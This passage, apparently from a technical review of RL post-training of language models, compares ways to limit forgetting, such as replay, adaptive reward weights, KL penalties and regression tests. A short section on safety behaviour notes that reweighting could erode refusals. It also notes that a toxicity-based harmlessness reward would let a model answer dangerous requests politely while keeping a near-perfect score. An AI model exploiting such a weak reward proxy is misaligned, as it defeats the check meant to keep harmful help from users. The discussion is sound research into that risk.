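A gain of almost 4 points from so few groups is surprising, and a comparison with simpler kinds of review makes the explanation less certain. Reviewing random prompts from earlier in training, at the same 2% budget, raised the average to 62.92, achieving 70% of ReMind's gain. Reviewing random mastered prompts raised it to 62.40. Most of the benefit therefore came from seeing some old prompts again, and only about one point came from tracking which ones had slipped.

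Passing a review did not guarantee lasting mastery either. Of the prompts that left the queue by step 200, the model later failed at least one of 16 rollouts on 11.5%, compared with 15.3% of the same prompts under GRPO. Returning prompts that had left the queue at random, within the same budget, gave an average of 63.78. The model still solved most of these prompts consistently, so the extra reviews probably displaced more useful ones.

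### Endogenous forgetting

Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, studied the same problem by measuring gains and losses separately. For each prompt, let $p_t$ be the success rate at checkpoint $t$ and $p^*_t$ the highest success rate at any checkpoint so far. The attained gain is the average of $p^*_t - p_0$ over prompts, and the unrecovered loss is the average of $p^*_t - p_t$. The overall improvement is the attained gain minus the unrecovered loss. When they trained Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics, for example, the attained gain was 28.2 points and the unrecovered loss was 17.5, so accuracy rose by only 10.7 points.

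They call the forgetting endogenous because it occurs on a fixed dataset with random sampling. The model's own progress determines which groups have mixed rewards and which answers it trains on. To test whether this changing mix of answers causes forgetting, they collected the correct answers from a reinforcement-learning run and used them for ordinary supervised training, once in the original order and once shuffled. The original order produced more unrecovered loss in all six combinations of model and task. The pattern persisted when the training data included answers from entirely correct groups, so forgetting occurred even when mastered prompts kept supplying a training signal. The lack of signal from such groups in reinforcement learning is therefore only part of the cause.

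Unrecovered losses were largest among prompts that started with low success rates. In mathematics and coding, they were largest for prompts with an initial success rate of 10% to 25%, and in logic puzzles, for prompts the model could not solve at first. This agrees with Qin and colleagues' results and suggests that recently acquired skills need more protection than old, reliable ones.

Shen and colleagues tested a remedy that stores every correct answer the model produces. Each update then combines the usual GRPO loss with a supervised loss, weighted by 0.1, on a sample of the stored answers. All rewards came from automatic correctness checks.

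| Model and task | pass@64 before training (%) | After standard training (%) | With replay (%) | Unrecovered loss (points), standard → replay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-3B, logic puzzles | 76.4 | 98.0 | 100.0 | 5.7 → 2.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, letter arithmetic | 22.4 | 31.8 | 59.4 | 0.2 → 1.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, mathematics | 63.6 | 54.0 | 62.7 | 9.6 → 3.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, mathematics | 60.2 | 42.7 | 57.8 | 7.7 → 1.7 |
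| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 77.3 | 68.8 | 75.5 | 17.5 → 4.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, coding | 84.8 | 70.3 | 83.7 | 7.9 → 4.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, coding | 85.8 | 80.0 | 83.5 | 6.3 → 3.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, coding | 80.8 | 69.8 | 77.9 | 9.1 → 6.6 |

In the six mathematics and coding runs, replay restored 60% to 92% of the pass@64 lost during standard training, and pass@1 changed by −0.9 to +6.9 points.

Unrecovered loss can be small even when training stalls, as happened with letter arithmetic, in which the model works out which digit each letter stands for. Standard training stalled within 150 steps because the model stopped producing correct answers to puzzles it had occasionally solved, and soon no group of answers provided a training signal. The unrecovered loss was only 0.2 points because a puzzle that falls from one success in 64 attempts to none loses less than 2 points. Replay kept those rare successes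 available, and pass@1 rose from 31.8% to 58.6%.

The measure also tends to overstate forgetting, because the highest of several noisy estimates is usually too high. Shen and colleagues correct for this by using half of the sampled answers to choose the best checkpoint and the other half to measure its success rate. With this correction, forgetting on the training prompts remained substantial in mathematics but was small in coding.

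The algorithm's replay also weights prompts by difficulty. It draws stored prompts in proportion to $1 - \hat p$, where $\hat p$ is the success rate in the prompt's latest group, and temporarily lowers the priority of prompts it has just replayed. A mastered prompt ($\hat p = 1$) has zero priority, so it returns to replay only after the model fails on it in normal training.

### When a mastered objective starts to fall

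An objective can deteriorate in another way, because several rewards compete within the same response. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, derive a rule for this. They consider an idealised training step that multiplies each response's probability by $e^{\eta s}$, where $s$ is the combined score and $\eta$ is the step size, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. For small steps, the average of reward $r_m$ changes by

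$$\Delta r_m \approx \eta\,\operatorname{Cov}(r_m, s),$$

averaged over prompts. An objective improves if responses with a high combined score also tend to score well on that objective, and it gets worse if they tend to score badly. If $s$ is a weighted sum, the covariance splits into two parts:

$$\operatorname{Cov}(r_m, s) = w_m \operatorname{Var}(r_m) + \sum_{k \ne m} w_k \operatorname{Cov}(r_m, r_k).$$

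The first part is never negative and shrinks as the objective's own weight falls. The second part grows as other objectives gain weight, and it can be negative.

Suppose a model gives three kinds of answer to a question.

| Response | Probability | Accuracy reward | Brevity reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long and correct | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |
| Short and correct | 0.3 | 1 | 1 |
| Short and wrong | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |

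Suppose a model has nearly mastered accuracy, with 90% of its answers correct, but only 40% of its answers are short, and all the wrong answers are short ones. The accuracy reward then has a variance of 0.09 and a covariance of −0.06 with the brevity reward. If accuracy has weight $w$ and brevity has weight $1-w$, the covariance between accuracy and the combined score is $0.09w - 0.06(1-w)$, which is positive only if $w$ is above 0.4. Weighting each skill by its headroom, 0.1 for accuracy and 0.6 for brevity, gives a $w$ of about 0.14. The covariance is then negative, so training on the combined score tends to lower accuracy.

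| Weights | Weight on accuracy | Covariance with the combined score | Accuracy after one step with $\eta = 0.5$ (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal | 0.50 | +0.015 | 90.8 |
| Proportional to headroom | 0.14 | −0.039 | 88.1 |
| Proportional to squared headroom | 0.03 | −0.056 | 87.1 |

Lu and Jiang measured how common such interference is by training small models on mathematics with rule-based 0/1 rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity. They counted interference when one objective fell from its peak by more than the noise and by more than 15% of its range while another improved. They tried ten ways of combining the rewards on each of three models, and interference occurred in 19 of the 30 runs, 18 of them on the two Qwen2.5 models. With GRPO, it occurred in 21 of 30. Accuracy ended at 53.5% when it was the only reward, compared with 35.9% when all three rewards had equal weights,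 so most of the loss in accuracy came from combining them.

Accuracy, the hardest of the three objectives, was always the one that suffered in these 19 runs. The results therefore support giving a hard objective more weight, but they do not show that a mastered objective declines when its weight is cut. A larger model, Ministral-8B, comes closer to showing such a decline. Its accuracy fell from 74% to 51%, while its clarity rose above 90% and its responses shrank to about 100 tokens.

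The covariance rule also missed the main decline. When Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy fell from 50% to 36%, almost no prompts had a negative covariance. Lu and Jiang point out that the rule describes only a single small step. In its basic form, it also assumes that training can adjust the responses to each prompt separately, so it leaves out interference between prompts.

The proposed remedy, COVER, tracks a running average of the covariance between each reward and the size of each response's update. If this average falls below a target, COVER raises that objective's weight. It never lowers a weight directly. With a high target, Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy fell 10.1 points from its peak instead of 14.9, and its final accuracy was 43.5% instead of 35.8%. The conciseness score dropped from 0.96 to 0.86.

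The covariance never reached that target, so COVER raised the accuracy weight at every step until it made up 74% of the total. A lower target of 0.15, within the covariance's usual range, brought no improvement. The accuracy weight therefore rose steadily throughout the successful runs, and a fixed schedule of the same shape might work as well. COVER also failed to prevent a collapse in summarisation, where summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about 4.

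When an objective approaches its maximum, its variance and covariance shrink, so COVER tends to raise its weight, whereas Focal Reward, which weights objectives by headroom, lowers it. On grade-school mathematics, for example, COVER raised the weight on accuracy from 33% to 44% after accuracy had levelled off. Accuracy ended at 83.0%, compared with 84.8% under equal weights.

### Whether adaptive weights repair the damage

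An adaptive weight rises again when performance falls, which should limit the decline. In the example above, suppose training continues in steps of 0.5 with weights proportional to headroom. If the weights stay at their starting values, accuracy falls from 90% to about 84% and needs about 15 steps to recover. If the algorithm recomputes the weights after every step, accuracy falls only to 86.5% and is back above 90% after seven steps.

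This recovery happens only because some answers are both short and correct. If every response satisfied exactly one of two objectives, headroom weights would push the model towards whichever objective was satisfied less often until both were at 50%, and an objective that started at 95% would never return there. Adaptive weights push the objectives towards balance without taking into account how well the model used to do.

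The evidence from rubrics is more encouraging. Under Focal Reward, average pass rates on easy criteria changed by about a point or less, even though an easy criterion's pass rate must fall a lot before the criterion regains much weight. A judge scores every criterion on every rollout, so the algorithm detects a decline immediately.

For prompts, the delay can be much longer. Qin and colleagues trained on about 123,000 prompts in batches of 256, so one pass took around 480 steps. If the model regressed on a prompt after training on it, a single-pass run gave that prompt no further training. Sampling in proportion to $1-\hat p$ makes this worse because it never returns to a prompt recorded as mastered, so any later regression on that prompt goes undetected.

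When a mastered prompt is sampled again, a focal factor weakens the correction. If the model's success rate on the prompt has slipped to $p = 0.9$, a group of eight rollouts contains at least one failure 57% of the time. With exactly one failure, F-GRPO with $\gamma = 1$ gives the group only an eighth of its weight under GRPO. The model therefore has to forget more before it receives a strong correction, and if it forgets so much that every rollout fails, the group again provides no correction.

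Liao and colleagues chose the opposite weighting for this reason in their method, MCPO. It keeps GRPO's effective weight for prompts with success rates up to 1/2 and holds the weight at 0.5 for higher rates below 1. At $p = 7/8$, this is 12 times the weight under F-GRPO with $\gamma = 1$. Used alone on Qwen3-8B-Base, the change raised average pass@1 on three mathematics competitions by only 0.3 points over DAPO.

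Delayed correction can also make performance oscillate. A prompt whose success rate goes from 0.2 to 0.8, then to 0.3 and finally to 0.9 changes by 1.7 in total but gains only 0.7. Shen and colleagues found many such cycles under standard training. With Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics, only 4.3% of prompts improved without a detected decline, compared with 16.8% with replay. These runs used no difficulty weights, and weights that react late could amplify the swings. The strict worst-task version of Multi-Task GRPO had this problem because its weight jumped between tasks and left Countdown with almost none.

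Adaptive weights cannot adjust for a skill that the reward does not measure. If a model trained on mathematics becomes worse at translation, that decline does not change any of the adaptive weights.

### Safety behaviour

Refusing harmful requests is one skill that could suffer this way. Many models refuse reliably before reward training begins, so a headroom rule would give a refusal criterion little weight, and most mathematics datasets contain no harmful requests.

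There is no direct evidence on how much this matters. Lu and Jiang included one dataset with a harmlessness reward, but the reward started at 0.999 because the classifier that supplied it detects toxic language, not compliance with dangerous requests. A model could start answering such requests politely and keep a nearly perfect score. The other experiments on forgetting measured mathematics, logic, coding and image or video reasoning, and none isolates the effect of reweighting on refusals.

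A suitable experiment would train the same model twice on the same mixture of ordinary and harmful requests, with a refusal reward in both runs, and change only whether the weights adapt. It would measure compliance with new harmful requests and refusals of harmless ones. A third run with a different learning rate would show whether any difference came from the size of the updates.

### Replay, KL penalties and regression tests

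In experiments on task sequences, Luo and colleagues compared replay, a KL penalty and other safeguards, and separated each one's effect on learning from its effect on retention. The table gives average contributions to final accuracy, in percentage points, relative to sequential training with no safeguard. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalises changes to the parameters that mattered most for earlier tasks.

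| Safeguard | Head start on later tasks | Learning each new task | Retention of earlier tasks | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KL penalty towards the model before the current task | +0.6 | −5.0 | +5.4 | +1.1 |
| EWC | −1.7 | +0.4 | +2.7 | +1.4 |
| Replay of old prompts with new responses | +2.4 | +4.9 | −0.9 | +6.4 |

The KL penalty was the best of the three at preventing forgetting, but it slowed new learning by almost as much as it reduced forgetting. Replay gave the best overall result without improving retention. The overall result therefore doesn't measure how well a model retains a particular skill, such as refusals.

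The choice of reference model also matters. Shen and colleagues applied the KL penalty relative to the model from before training, which lacks skills learned later. On mathematics, the penalty restricted learning and still left more unrecovered loss than replay did. On coding, where the starting model already solved most problems within 64 attempts, a strong penalty preserved that coverage but sharply limited further gains. Replay also kept training stable at learning rates where standard training collapsed, but the KL penalty did not do so consistently.

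MCPO applies its KL penalty only to mastered prompts, so the model remains free to change its answers to unsolved ones. The penalty compares the model with its state before the latest update. It ignores any token whose log-probability has moved by less than 0.01, which is about a 1% change in probability, and penalises larger changes. The penalty alone raised average pass@1 on the three competitions by 3.0 points over DAPO, compared with 3.1 for the full method. Two of these tests have only 30 problems each, so the gain was measured on few questions. In the comparison by Qin and colleagues, the full method beat GRPO by 1.05 points, and ReMind beat GRPO by 3.81.

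Replay can use stored answers or generate new ones. In experiments by Luo and colleagues, new answers worked better, and stored ones did worse than no replay. Qin and colleagues found that three methods that reuse stored answers improved on GRPO by 0.9 to 1.8 points, less than ReMind did with new ones. But stored answers improved pass@1 in seven of the eight settings that Shen and colleagues tested. Shen and colleagues kept only correct answers and added them to the full batch through a separate supervised loss, while Luo and colleagues let old material replace part of the current batch. A clear advantage of stored answers is that they can bring back a solution the model no longer produces.

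Both forms of replay cover only prompts in the training data, and both are affected by the checker's mistakes. If the checker accepts a wrong answer, ReMind counts the prompt as mastered, and replaying stored "correct" answers keeps training the model on the error.

Regression tests on held-out prompts cover a wider range of skills because they can include those with no training reward. A developer fixes the test set before training, measures the starting model and repeats the test at regular checkpoints. The set should not consist only of prompts that the model passed in one small sample, because their scores will tend to fall on the next test by chance. It also needs to be large enough to distinguish a real decline from sampling noise. With one response per prompt, a fall from 95% to 90% is less than two standard errors on 200 prompts but more than four on 1,000.

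If the model fails a test, the developer can return to an earlier checkpoint, strengthen the KL penalty or add prompts similar to the test prompts to the training mixture. The test prompts themselves should stay out of that mixture, because a model trained on them can pass by memorising the answers.
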